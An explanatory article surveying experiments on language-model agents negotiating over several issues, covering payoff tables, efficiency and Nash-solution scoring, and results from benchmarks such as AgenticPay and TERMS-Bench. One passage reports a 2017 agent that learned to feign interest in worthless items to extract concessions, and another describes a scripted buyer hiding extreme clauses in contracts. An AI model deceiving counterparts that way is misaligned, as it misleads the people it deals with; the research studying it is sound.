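# How Language-Model Agents Negotiate over Several Issues: The Experimental Evidence

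## What is negotiated and how an experiment scores it

Multi-issue negotiation is bargaining over several terms at once, such as the salary, start date and location of a job. It differs from haggling over a single price because the parties seldom care about every term equally. A candidate who badly wants to work from home may accept a lower salary to do so, and an employer short of money may welcome the trade. Both do better than if they had met halfway on each term.

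Language-model agents have begun to do this kind of bargaining. A language model is the AI system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal and the ability to act, which in a negotiation means making and accepting offers. To test these agents, an experimenter gives each one a private list of what every outcome is worth, lets them exchange messages, and calculates how many points each side earned from the final agreement. Because the experimenter knows both lists, she can also calculate the best deal the agents could have reached and how far short of it they fell. Studies measure this shortfall differently, so the same deal can score 75% on one measure and 25% on another.

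### Issues, packages and payoff tables

An issue is one term that the parties have to settle. A package is a proposed agreement that specifies one option for every issue. An agent's payoff table is a private list of how many points each option on each issue is worth to that agent.

In the game used by Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two agents divide two issues of 100 units each. The units could be hours of machine time and hours of a technician's time. Agent 1 earns 2 points for each unit of the first issue and 1 point for each unit of the second, while agent 2 earns 1 and 2. If they split both issues equally, each agent earns 150 points, for a total of 300. If agent 1 takes all of the first issue and agent 2 takes all of the second, each earns 200, for a total of 400.

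Both agents gain by trading units of one issue for units of the other. Starting from the even split, agent 1 gives up one unit of the second issue, losing 1 point, and receives one unit of the first, gaining 2. Agent 2 also loses 1 point and gains 2. Each swap leaves both agents 1 point better off, so fifty swaps raise each agent's score from 150 to 200. Negotiation researchers use the terms "logrolling" and "integrative trade" for exchanges in which each party concedes on what it values less and gains on what it values more.

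Many experiments offer a fixed menu of options on each issue instead of divisible units. One payoff table in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of talks among several parties, covers five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible packages. The party with this table can earn up to 44 points on environmental and noise controls, up to 26 on workforce transition, and no more than 10 on each of the other three issues. Moving from its second-best to its best option on noise controls gains it 17 points, more than it could lose by fully conceding any one of the three minor issues. On one of those minor issues, two options are worth 10 points each, so the party can concede from one to the other without losing any points.

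Whether a pair can gain by trading depends on how their two tables compare. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, illustrate this with two people sharing a pizza. If both are hungry, the number of slices is an opposed issue (the literature says "distributive"), because every slice one person eats is a slice the other does not. If both like cheese, the amount of cheese is a compatible issue, because they want the same thing and only have to discover it. If one is much hungrier and the other cares a great deal about a thick crust, slices and crust are tradable, and the second person can give up slices for crust. Issues are tradable only in combination. In the two-issue game above, each issue on its own is purely opposed, and the agents can gain by trading only when they bargain over both at once.

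Some tables combine these structures. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), a study of people bargaining with an AI system, uses 16 issues with seven options each, or about 33 trillion packages. With that many packages, the parties have to learn about each other's priorities through their offers. Most of the joint gain comes from trades across issues, and at least one issue is purely opposed. On another issue, whether utilities are included, the sixth of the seven options gives the best joint result, so the pair loses points by settling at either extreme.

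### Creating value and claiming it

Each party also has a reservation value, the payoff in points it gets if the talks fail, and should refuse any deal worth less. This is the value of what business schools call the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

The zone of possible agreement is the set of packages that give every party more than its reservation value. Suppose each agent in the two-issue game can earn 100 points elsewhere. The even split and the full trade are both inside the zone, since they give each agent 150 and 200 points respectively. If agent 1 instead takes all of the first issue and half of the second, it earns 250 points and agent 2 earns exactly 100. Under the formal definitions in the appendix to *PieArena*, by Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), this package is just outside the zone, because a party that gains nothing from a deal may reasonably prefer to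 avoid the effort and risk. Giving agent 2 one more unit of the second issue changes the payoffs to 249 and 102, which brings the package inside the zone.

The lopsided package also lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of packages from which no party can gain without another losing. Agent 1 already holds every unit of the issue it values more, so any change that helps agent 2 must take something from agent 1. But a package on the frontier can still fall short of the highest combined score. Here the two agents together have 350 points, 50 fewer than under the full trade, because agent 1 holds 50 units that agent 2 values twice as much as agent 1 does.

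Creating value means raising the total that the parties gain above their reservation values. Claiming value means taking a larger part of that total. The fifty swaps that lead from the even split to the full trade create value, and both agents benefit. When agent 1 then demands half of the second issue, it claims value, gaining 50 points while agent 2 loses 100. If the agents could also divide a sum of money that both value equally, agent 1 could claim more without shrinking the total. For this reason, a negotiation that includes a price often has many efficient deals that differ only in how they divide the total.

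People often overlook the chance to create value. Two experiments in Thompson and Hastie's *Social perception in negotiation* (1990) found that most negotiators initially expected the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (1992) calls this the fixed-pie error and credits it to earlier work, including a 1983 paper by Bazerman and Neale. Negotiators in the 1990 experiments did most of their learning about the other side within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more. A substantial number also failed to notice when both sides wanted the same thing. This mistake was unrelated to the fixed-pie error, so an experiment with only tradable issues will not detect it.

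A language-model agent that splits every issue down the middle gets the same result as a negotiator who believes in a fixed pie, but it may instead favour what looks fair or have lost track of its payoff table. The points alone cannot distinguish these causes. Albayaydh and Zhao designed their game so that the fair-looking split and the efficient one would differ, which makes the loss from splitting evenly visible in the score.

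### From a deal to a score

Write u₁ and u₂ for the points that the two agents earn from a deal, and b₁ and b₂ for their reservation values. The joint surplus is what they gain between them by not walking away:

Joint surplus = (u₁ − b₁) + (u₂ − b₂)

Efficiency is the joint surplus reached, divided by the largest joint surplus possible in that game:

Efficiency = [(u₁ − b₁) + (u₂ − b₂)] ÷ (largest possible joint surplus)

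With reservation values of 100 each, the full trade yields a joint surplus of 200 and the even split yields 100, so the even split scores 50%. Without subtracting the reservation values, it scores 300 out of 400, or 75%. Albayaydh and Zhao do not subtract anything, which does not distort the score in their game because failed talks earn zero. The percentage becomes misleading when agents would earn something without a deal and the study does not subtract it. If each agent takes all of the issue it cares less about, the worst possible trade, each earns 100 points. That is no more than it would have earned without a deal, but the outcome still scores 50% if the reservation values are not subtracted. To compare percentages from two studies, a reader therefore has to know what the agents would have earned without a deal and whether the score subtracts it.

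| Measure | Even split | Full trade | Lopsided deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for agent 1 / agent 2 | 150 / 150 | 200 / 200 | 250 / 100 |
| Efficiency with no fallback | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Efficiency with a fallback of 100 each | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Agent 1's surplus share with that fallback | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distance to the Pareto frontier, in points | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to the Nash solution, in points | 71 | 0 | 112 |
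| Product of the two gains with that fallback | 2,500 | 10,000 | 0 |

The surplus share measures claiming. It is the fraction of the joint surplus that one party takes:

Surplus share of agent 1 = (u₁ − b₁) ÷ joint surplus

An agent can get a large share of a small surplus. Agent 1 gets 50% in both the even split and the full trade, but it gains twice as much in the full trade. Failed negotiations produce no surplus to divide and therefore no shares, so an average of surplus shares excludes them unless the experimenter assigns them a number.

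Distance to the Pareto frontier treats the two payoffs as coordinates on a graph and measures the straight line from the deal to the nearest point on the frontier. If f₁ and f₂ are the payoffs at a point on the frontier, then:

Frontier distance = smallest value of √[(u₁ − f₁)² + (u₂ − f₂)²] over all points on the frontier

The nearest points to the even split are the packages worth 180 to one party and 210 to the other, about 67 points away. The lopsided deal has a distance of zero, so this measure scores it the same as the full trade. A straight-line distance also changes with the scale of the payoff tables. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) scales both parties' payoffs from 0 to 1, which would turn those 67 points into 0.22.

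None of these measures combines the size of the gain with the fairness of its division. The Nash bargaining solution does, and John Nash derived it in 1950 from a short list of conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. It is the package, among those that leave neither party below its reservation value, with the highest product of gains:

Nash solution = the package with the largest (u₁ − b₁) × (u₂ − b₂)

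A deal that leaves one party with no gain has a product of zero, however much the other earns. In the two-issue game, the Nash solution is the full trade, with a product of 10,000. Another advantage of the Nash solution is that multiplying every number in one agent's table by ten doesn't change it. Efficiency, by contrast, adds the two agents' points, which makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both.

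Researchers score deals against the Nash solution in at least two ways. *Personalized Affective Perception* measures the straight-line distance from the deal to the solution. The even split ranks above the lopsided deal on this measure but below it on distance from the frontier. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), which uses a diffusion model to generate bargains, divides the average product of gains by the average of the largest possible products. The even split scores 25% on this ratio, half its efficiency with the same fallback, because a product falls faster than a sum when both gains shrink.

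*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which trains small language models to bargain, uses a different denominator. It compares an agent's result with the most that agent could have earned from a deal that was both efficient and fair. This is a sensible target for training a single agent, but the score measures only that agent's result, not the joint surplus.

Agents can do well on efficiency and poorly on fairness. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested language models as buyers and sellers on 160 tasks and counted a deal as efficient if it came within a small margin of the frontier. A Claude model made efficient deals most often, at 21.2%, but many of its agreements were lopsided. GPT-5.4 made them only 14.5% of the time. The two models were almost level on deals that were both efficient and fairly divided, at 8.5% and 8.1%. The fairness test was loose, since a split of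 about 72 to 28 on the frontier itself would still pass.

### Negotiations that end without a deal

The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. The rest are impasses. An impasse does harm only if some package would have left every party better off. If no such package exists, the zone of possible agreement is empty and walking away is the right result. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) therefore computes its agreement rate only over negotiations in which a mutually beneficial deal exists.

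Impasses can disappear from a study's results through the choice of average. Take two pairs of agents that each play the two-issue game 100 times, with a fallback of 100 points. The first pair reaches agreement 40 times and finds the full trade every time. The second pair always agrees, and always on the even split. Averaged over completed deals, the first pair has an efficiency of 100% and the second 50%. With each impasse counted as zero, the first pair drops to 40% and the second stays at 50%. The figures obey a simple identity:

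Average over all negotiations = deal rate × average over agreed deals

Readers can work out any one of the three figures from the other two. *TERMS-Bench* reports all three for the payoff of the agent under test, so readers can distinguish an agent that reliably reaches agreement from one that rarely does but gets a large payoff when it succeeds. It also includes loss-making agreements in the average as negative numbers. Rounding them up to zero would make accepting a bad deal look no worse than refusing it.

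Scores that count only completed deals can hide large differences in how often models reach agreement. Davidson and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models by having copies of the same model negotiate with each other over two opposed issues that the two sides weighted differently. In completed deals, GPT-4 averaged 0.52 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, and Claude 2 averaged 0.53. But GPT-4 reached agreement in 5% of its games and Claude 2 in 68%, so their averages over all games were 0.03 and 0.36. The GPT-4 figures rest on few runs because the model was expensive at the time, though chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

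The deal rate depends on how the experimenter recognises a deal. When agents write freely, a program has to search their messages for an acceptance and for the terms. Albayaydh and Zhao first measured a deal rate of 70% for a small Llama model in unstructured talks. After they repaired the program and ran the 30 negotiations again, the rate was 90%, with an efficiency of 0.753 over agreed deals and 0.678 over all 30. When they read the three remaining failures, they found that the agents had plainly agreed in two of them. In one, an agent had never written the required word "ACCEPT", and in the other, an agent had put it on the same line as the terms. In the third failure, an agent had announced its acceptance of its own counter-proposal. The true rate was therefore close to 97%, and most of the gap between the two efficiency figures came from deals the program missed.

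A plain efficiency score also leaves out the time taken to reach a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, reports efficiency both as the share of the best possible surplus that the parties realised and as that share discounted for every round they took. If each round after the first reduces the remaining surplus by a tenth, a perfect trade in the third round is worth 81% of the same trade in the first.

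## Simulations between two models over a scored package

In the most common experiment on multi-issue bargaining by language models, two models take the two sides and exchange messages until they agree on a package or run out of rounds. Because there are no human participants to recruit, the experimenter can run the same game hundreds of times and change one payoff or swap one model between runs.

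Davidson and colleagues built a typical version. In one of its games, a landlord and a tenant have ten rounds to settle a rental agreement, and both get zero if they leave any issue open. Before each message, an agent writes a private note of what it would accept on each issue. Every model plays both roles and goes both first and second, and the researchers average the results so that an advantage from being the landlord or going first isn't mistaken for skill. The notes also let them check whether an agent follows its own plan. Claude 2 scored 0.79 out of 1 on this check, so a fair number of its offers were worse for it than the terms it had just noted as acceptable.

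### From dividing hats to structured games

The design is older than today's language models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of people divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) over text chat. Each person privately saw how many points each item was worth to them, with the whole pile worth 10. Some items had value for both people, so they could not both score 10. Afterwards, each person reported the division separately, and both got zero if the reports conflicted.

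The researchers collected 5,808 of these dialogues and trained small neural networks to imitate them. The networks wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. To correct this, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a network bargained repeatedly with a fixed copy of the imitator and was adjusted to earn more points. They also added planning. At each turn, the network drafted ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the best average result.

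An agent with both additions beat the imitator by 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people it won by only 4.6 to 4.2, and the agreement rate dropped from 94.4% to 57.2%. The agent tended to rephrase the same demand repeatedly. This worked on the imitator, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Of the deals the agent reached with people, 82.4% lay on the Pareto frontier, compared with 66.2% for the imitator. But with failed talks counted as zero, the agent and its human partner together averaged 8.8 points, while the imitator and its partner averaged 10.5.

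The agent also learned to feign interest in items that were worth nothing to it. In one dialogue, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It opened by asking for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it gave up the books and asked for only the hats. The human accepted, and the agent scored 10 points to the human's 6. The researchers had not programmed this tactic, which the agent learned by pursuing points.

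The trick wasted no value. Each hat was worth only 2 points to the human, so the pair could not have scored more than 16 in total. The agent's sham concession gained it the second hat. If it had given that hat up, the human would have scored 8 and the agent 5. The dialogue therefore earns a perfect efficiency score, and only the surplus share shows how lopsided it was.

Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *CaSiNo*, objected that people have little to say about arbitrary hats and balls, so most of the 2017 dialogues only exchanged offers. They collected 1,030 conversations in which two campers divide nine packages of extra food, water and firewood, three of each. Each camper had a private order of priority and prepared reasons for it, such as a planned hike or a large bonfire. A package was worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its priority, and both campers got 5 points if either walked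 away. The campers then rated their satisfaction and how much they liked each other. Some who had done badly were still satisfied because they found the other side's reasons convincing.

The campsite story made the conversations richer, but the payoffs leave little to gain from trade. If two campers have exactly opposite priorities, the best division is worth 42 points in total. Handing out the packages at random would yield 36 on average, which is 81% efficient after subtracting the fallback from both totals. If both have the same priorities, every division is worth 36, so trade can't raise the total. Readers therefore need to know what a careless division would have earned to interpret a high efficiency score in this game.

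Davidson and colleagues applied the design to general-purpose language models and varied the structure of the issues. They excluded Meta's Llama 2 models, which failed to reach any agreement in ten attempts at a one-issue game. When two copies of GPT-4 negotiated over one compatible issue, on which both sides wanted the same thing, their completed deals earned 0.99 of the maximum. Claude 2 earned 0.61, so its copies often settled for a compromise that neither wanted. With two opposed issues that the sides weighted differently, no model averaged above 0.56 in its completed deals, barely better than the 0.5 from splitting everything evenly. GPT-4 was thus good at finding a shared interest, but no model gained much by trading one issue for another.

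### Contracts with a price and other terms

*From Chats to Markets* tested more recent models and introduced the AgenticPay benchmark. Each of its 160 tasks ends in a contract with a price and several other terms. The agents buy goods, order food, book rides and rent apartments. For an apartment, for example, two agents read a description and look at pictures, then settle the rent, the length of the lease and the utilities. The two agents in a task have a deal only when both submit the same contract in a fixed format, which avoids most of the difficulty of identifying an agreement in free text.

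In the benchmark, each side's gain in money is a simple sum:

Buyer's gain = value of the product − price + value of the other terms to the buyer

Seller's gain = price − cost of the product + value of the other terms to the seller

Adding the two agents' payoffs cancels the price. The price therefore only divides the surplus, and the other terms determine its size. Suppose that a long lease is worth $200 to a landlord and costs a tenant $50 in lost flexibility. The pair should agree on the long lease and lower the rent to compensate the tenant. An agent that knew both sides' preferences could pick the option with the highest combined value on each term and then haggle over the price. The task is hard because neither agent knows the other's preferences.

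*From Chats to Markets* divides each side's gain by the largest possible joint surplus, so the two shares add up to 1 on the frontier. A contract counts as efficient if the shares add up to at least 0.95, and as fair if their product is at least 0.20. An even split of the full surplus gives a product of 0.25. The overall score, from 0 to 100, gives 20 points for an immediate agreement and up to 80 more depending on the product of the shares. Each further round takes off 1%. Scores in the forties are not as bad as they look, since an immediate deal that realises 60% of the surplus and splits it evenly scores about 49.

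The same model played every buyer and seller in a task. The table gives the results, with joint surplus averaged over all tasks and failures counted as zero.

| Model | Overall score | Score with one buyer and one seller | Score with more parties | Joint surplus | Ran out of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 47.3 | 40.6 | 54% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 41% | 3.1% |
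| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 35.3 | 34.6 | 43% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 25.1 | 30.9 | 23.2 | 35% | 5.7% |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 29% | 8.2% |

The models seldom used all 20 permitted rounds. They stopped after three to seven on average, but their contracts left 33% to 43% of the possible surplus unclaimed. The Claude model with the frontier rate of 21.2% was Sonnet 4.6. For every model, at most 8.9% of agreements were both efficient and fair.

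*From Chats to Markets* concludes that models reach agreement easily but have difficulty reaching good agreements. The first part holds better for the strong models than for the weak ones. InternVL3-38B realised 57% of the possible surplus in the contracts it agreed on, but only 29% over all its tasks. The second figure counts failures as zero, so only about half of its tasks can have ended in a valid deal, although it ran out of rounds in only 8.2% of them. Many of the other failures were presumably contracts that cost one side money, which do not count as deals in the benchmark.

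The low frontier rates may also partly reflect the choice of partner, because 120 of the 160 tasks have several buyers, several sellers or both. On those tasks, the benchmark compares each contract with the best one that any pair could have signed, so an agent that negotiates a perfect contract with the wrong partner still falls short of the frontier. But partner choice does not explain the whole shortfall, because with failures counted as zero, Gemini realised only 58% of the surplus on the 40 tasks with one buyer and one seller, compared with 52% on the rest.

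Another likely cause is that the instructions told agents to keep confidential both their preferences and the highest or lowest price they would accept. Hiding a price limit is ordinary bargaining sense, but hiding priorities does more harm because the agent can then convey them only through its offers. Better guesses about the opponent helped only a little. On a subset of 32 tasks, Qwen scored 20.3 with no written estimate of its opponent, 24.5 with one, and 25.9 when it also simulated the opponent's replies.

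The ranking of the models depends partly on the scoring formula. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the overall score, which rewards GPT-5.4's lower rate of timeouts, but Claude realised slightly more joint surplus. When the researchers rescored the same contracts assuming that each extra improvement in a term is worth less than the last, Claude moved ahead of Gemini as well. Under every formula, the three commercial models stayed ahead of Qwen and InternVL3, whose weights anyone can download.

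Negotiating over several terms also gives a dishonest agent more places to hide a harmful one. In a small test, a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but slipped an extreme clause into the wording, such as a right to refunds for a century. Sellers run by GPT-5.4 and Qwen consistently noticed the clauses and refused them. The demands were blatant and the buyer did not adapt, so the test is weak evidence of how sellers would handle a subtler attempt.

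### A contract for quantity and payment

The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu, came much closer to the best possible result. A shop orders goods from a manufacturer, and the two must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60. The shop knows whether it faces high demand, averaging 80 units, or low demand, averaging 40. The manufacturer knows only that the two are equally likely. Their profits are:

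Shop's profit = 60 × expected units sold − payment

Manufacturer's profit = payment − 30 × quantity

The payment cancels out of the joint profit, as the price does in AgenticPay, so joint profit depends only on the quantity. The best quantity equals average demand, which is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. If the pair compromises on 60, the formulas give about 83% of the best joint profit when demand is high and 62% when it is low.

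Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which describes how two fully rational parties would bargain. Each party makes the offers that serve it best given its beliefs about the other, and revises those beliefs sensibly after every offer. The calculation draws on a 2015 bargaining model by Feng and colleagues. If the shop makes the first offer, its order reveals its demand and the two agree at once. If the manufacturer makes the first offer, a shop with high demand accepts it, and a shop with low demand rejects it and makes a counter-offer that the manufacturer accepts. Averaged over the experiment's conditions, rational parties would need 1.25 rounds to agree.

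The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in mirror-play. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the maximum joint profit, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds. Manufacturers that opened the talks proposed about 60 units on average, roughly the midpoint of the two demand levels. Rational manufacturers would have opened with an offer that only a high-demand shop would accept. The models still reached a good quantity by making and rejecting offers until they found one.

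This high efficiency is consistent with the poor results on AgenticPay. Liang and Xu gave both agents the formulas for both profits and hid only the level of demand. Only one term affected the joint profit, and the agents had no unknown priorities to uncover. The experiment therefore tests whether models can calculate and bargain under known rules more than whether they can discover a trade.

The extra rounds matter only if a deal loses value with delay. The prompt gave each side a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each round of waiting. After discounting, average efficiency fell from 95.4% to 66.2%, and the loss ranged from 21 to 34 percentage points depending on the factors. The efficiency of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max fell from 98.7% to 50.8% because it took 3.75 rounds on average. However, a round between two models lasts seconds, and few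 real firms would lose even a tenth of a contract's value in that time. Liang and Xu therefore treat the discounted figures as a stress test.

Some of the weaker models signed contracts that lost them money, despite instructions to refuse any such deal. The most capable model from each company never did so, while the middle tier did so in 0.6% of negotiations and the lowest tier in 19.2%. Nearly all of these failures came from GPT-4o-mini, which signed such contracts in 36.2% of its negotiations, and Qwen2.5-14B, which did so in 20.0%. They were the only two models in the study that do not work through a problem before answering. In about four out of five failures, the shop had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

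Such mistakes hardly affect efficiency. If a shop orders the right quantity but pays too much for it, the contract is still efficient, because the manufacturer gains what the shop loses. Money-losing contracts account for only 0.6 of the 4.6 points of efficiency that the models lost on average. A firm that looked only at joint profit would miss a fault that could lose it money on one contract in five.

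The discount factors had little effect on the size of the joint profit but a large effect on how it was divided. The shop took 70.9% when it was patient and the manufacturer was not, and 40.2% when the factors were reversed. Rational parties would have given a patient shop 91% and an impatient one 13%, so the models' splits were closer to even in both cases.

Liang and Xu report that patience explains 90% of the explained variation in these shares, which is 13.8% of the total variation. Patience, the level of demand, who opened and the tier of the model together explained 15.4%. The remaining 85% or so came from chance and from factors the calculation left out, including which company had made the model. The shop's average share in mirror-play varied by company from 40% for OpenAI's models to 70% for Alibaba's, a gap about as wide as the one between patient and impatient shops.

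A firm that writes its agent's prompt can state any discount factor, whatever its real losses from delay. When each round of delay reduced a deal's value by 10%, stating the true discount factor earned the most on average for all nine models as manufacturers, but five of the nine earned more as shops when the prompt understated their patience. In the experiment, though, both agents received both discount factors, whereas a firm in a real negotiation can change only its own agent's prompt and cannot make the other side believe the stated factor.

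The differences between companies did not depend on persuasive language or on the discount factors in the prompt. When Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers, agreement fell slightly to 96.4% and efficiency to 92.8%, but the companies kept their distinct patterns of division. When the researchers deleted the discount factors, the order of the companies stayed the same, although the negotiations took longer.

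### An agent's skill and its partner's weakness

When Qwen3-Max negotiated with a copy of itself, the copy playing the shop took 91.4% of the joint profit and the copy playing the manufacturer kept 8.6%. Qwen3-Max could be a formidable buyer, or an ordinary buyer facing a very weak seller. A mirror-play score cannot distinguish the two, because any share one copy gains is lost by the other.

Liang and Xu also ran cross-play, pairing the most capable models of the three companies in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement. Qwen3-Max took about 60% when it bought from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, some 30 points less than when it bought from itself, and kept 27.3% when it sold to them. Most of its apparent strength as a buyer in mirror-play therefore came from its weakness as a seller. Gemini-3-Pro looked unremarkable in mirror-play, where the buyer took 53.9%, but it took 66.7% when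 it bought from the other two models and kept 47.9% when it sold to them.

The joint result has the same ambiguity. If a pair leaves value unclaimed, one agent may have failed to communicate its priorities, or the other may have failed to take them into account. A single pairing can't show which happened, but swapping the roles can narrow it down. Efficiency was 91.9% when Qwen3-Max sold to GPT-5.2 and above 98% when GPT-5.2 sold to Qwen3-Max, which suggests that the lower efficiency came from how Qwen3-Max behaves as a seller.

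Even a full set of pairings measures an agent only against the opponents in the set. Davidson and colleagues found that Google's chat-bison reached agreement in 19% of its games against itself and 43% against other models, while Claude 2's rate fell from 61% to 50%, so neither model has a single agreement rate that holds across opponents. The 2017 agent is a starker example. It beat its imitator by two to one but barely outscored people, because it had learned its tactics from a partner that gave in.

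*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second model with a program. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, fixed rules decide what the counterpart offers, when it accepts and when it walks away. The rules depend on the counterpart's price limit, urgency and bargaining stance, which the researchers know but the agent does not. GPT-5.2 puts the program's decisions into words but cannot change them. Every model faces the same 1,800 episodes, so differences in scores come from the models being tested, not from a change of partner.

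The researchers can also calculate how well an ideal agent would do against this program. Of the 13 models, all but GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in over 90% of the episodes where one was possible. Their average share of the surplus in those episodes ranged from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini got 19%, while a simple rule that gave up 30% of its remaining room at every offer got 39%. The researchers also controlled how informative the program's messages were, and all 13 models earned less when the wording revealed the counterpart's stance.

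A model that does well against a fixed program may do worse against people or other models. The tasks in TERMS-Bench also cover only price negotiation, so they measure how much of a given surplus an agent can claim. Zhang and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a package of several issues, where the agent would first have to find a trade between them.

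## Experiments that control what each side knows

A pair of agents can miss a trade because one misreads what the other wants, or because it understands what the other wants but ignores this when making offers. Both failures produce the same final score, so researchers distinguish them by separately testing whether an agent can infer the other's preferences, or by putting those preferences in its prompt and seeing whether the bargaining changes.

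In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested how well models read a negotiation, without having them negotiate a whole deal. The models are now several generations old. The researchers built 35 tasks from four collections of negotiations between people, including the hats-and-balls and campsite dialogues. The tasks included working out what a deal contained, labeling the tactic in a message, naming the partner's priorities and writing the next message.

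After reading a campsite dialogue, GPT-4 named the partner's top priority 79% of the time and the lowest priority 69% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three goods. Dialogues between a recruiter and a job candidate, which covered five issues, were much harder. GPT-4 gave too few valid answers on these to be scored, and no other model named the recruiter's top priority clearly more often than the 20% expected from guessing.

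Five experts, including some of the study's authors, also rated the models' messages on a scale from 1 to 5. In the hats-and-balls game, GPT-4's messages were about as coherent as people's (4.47 against 4.50) but less strategic (4.04 against 4.39). In the campsite game, GPT-4 came close to people on both measures. The other general-purpose models scored lower than people on strategy in both games. When one camper said they were good at making fire and could give up all the wood, the models did not use this in their counter-offers. The models also tended to agree to unfair offers.

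Kwon and colleagues found another source of missed trades. As a dialogue grew longer, GPT-4 became better at naming its partner's priorities but worse at naming its own. Before a campsite dialogue began, it always named its own highest and lowest priorities correctly. During the dialogue, it named the highest correctly 90% of the time and the lowest 75% of the time, even though its payoff table was still in the prompt.

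### A car sale with ten terms

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that ran whole negotiations and varied what each side knew. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller bargained over ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each agent's payoff was a weighted sum over these terms. The researchers drew new weights at random for every trial but fixed some of the signs, so that the buyer always preferred a lower price and the seller a higher one. They scaled each agent's payoff from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best.

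Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, played both roles, and the researchers later repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. They ran 100 trials in each of four conditions, in which neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller or both received a list of the other side's preferences. The list labeled each preference critical, important or flexible, without numbers. It came with explicit instructions to use the other side's critical items as leverage and never to give anything away for free.

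The first two payoff columns below are averages over agreed deals. The last two are those averages multiplied by the deal rate, so that each failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Who had the list | Buyer, agreed deals | Seller, agreed deals | No deal | Buyer, all trials | Seller, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
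| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Giving only the seller the list raised the buyer's payoff by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. If the seller had used the list well, the opposite should have happened. The buyer's gain is too large to attribute to chance, but a change as big as the seller's loss would appear about one time in ten even if the list had no effect. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. For both models, it is safer to conclude that the list did not help the seller than that it did harm.

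Qwen's negotiations failed more often when only the seller had the list. When failed negotiations count as zero, Qwen's buyers no longer gain and its sellers lose more. DeepSeek-R1's failure rate barely changed (10% against 11%), so its buyers still gained under this scoring.

The agents used the list to reach better deals for the pair as a whole, although the side that held it did not gain. When both agents had the list, the average distance from their deals to the Pareto frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053, and with DeepSeek-R1 it fell from 0.109 to 0.074. Both drops are much larger than chance would produce.

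### Concessions that bring nothing in return

To find out what happened to the advantage, Cosentino and colleagues examined the private reasoning that both models write before each message. Another language model read this reasoning and recorded what the agent believed about the other side, for example that the buyer wanted a lower price. A belief counted as correct if it concerned one of the other side's five most heavily weighted preferences and had the direction right. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, and sellers reached that level more slowly.

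That figure shows that the informed agents read and referred to the answers in their prompts, so it is limited evidence of insight. The uninformed agents are a better test of inference, and they also beat chance, though by less. Other work suggests that models' unaided inference could be improved. In talks among several parties, *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) used a language model only to extract cues from the conversation, then fed them to a statistical model that updated its estimates over time. This method identified preferences more accurately than asking the language model directly.

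Cosentino and colleagues then compared each offer with the same agent's previous offer, using two measures. The concession measure records how far the agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted:

Concession = sum of (direction the other side is thought to want × change in the offer), over the terms mentioned in the agent's reasoning, leaving out negative results

The own-gain measure records whether the same offer improved the agent's position on its own top priorities:

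Own gain = average of (direction the agent wants × change in the offer), over the agent's top priorities

Suppose a seller's three top priorities are a high price, a low trade-in allowance and a late delivery. The seller notes that the buyer wants a lower price and cuts its price from $40,000 to $37,000. The seller's permitted prices run from $25,000 to $55,000, so the change is −0.1 when that range is scaled from 0 to 1. Multiplying the change by the buyer's preferred direction, −1, gives a concession of 0.1. The seller wants a higher price, so the cut contributes −0.1 to its own gain, or −0.033 after averaging over the three priorities.

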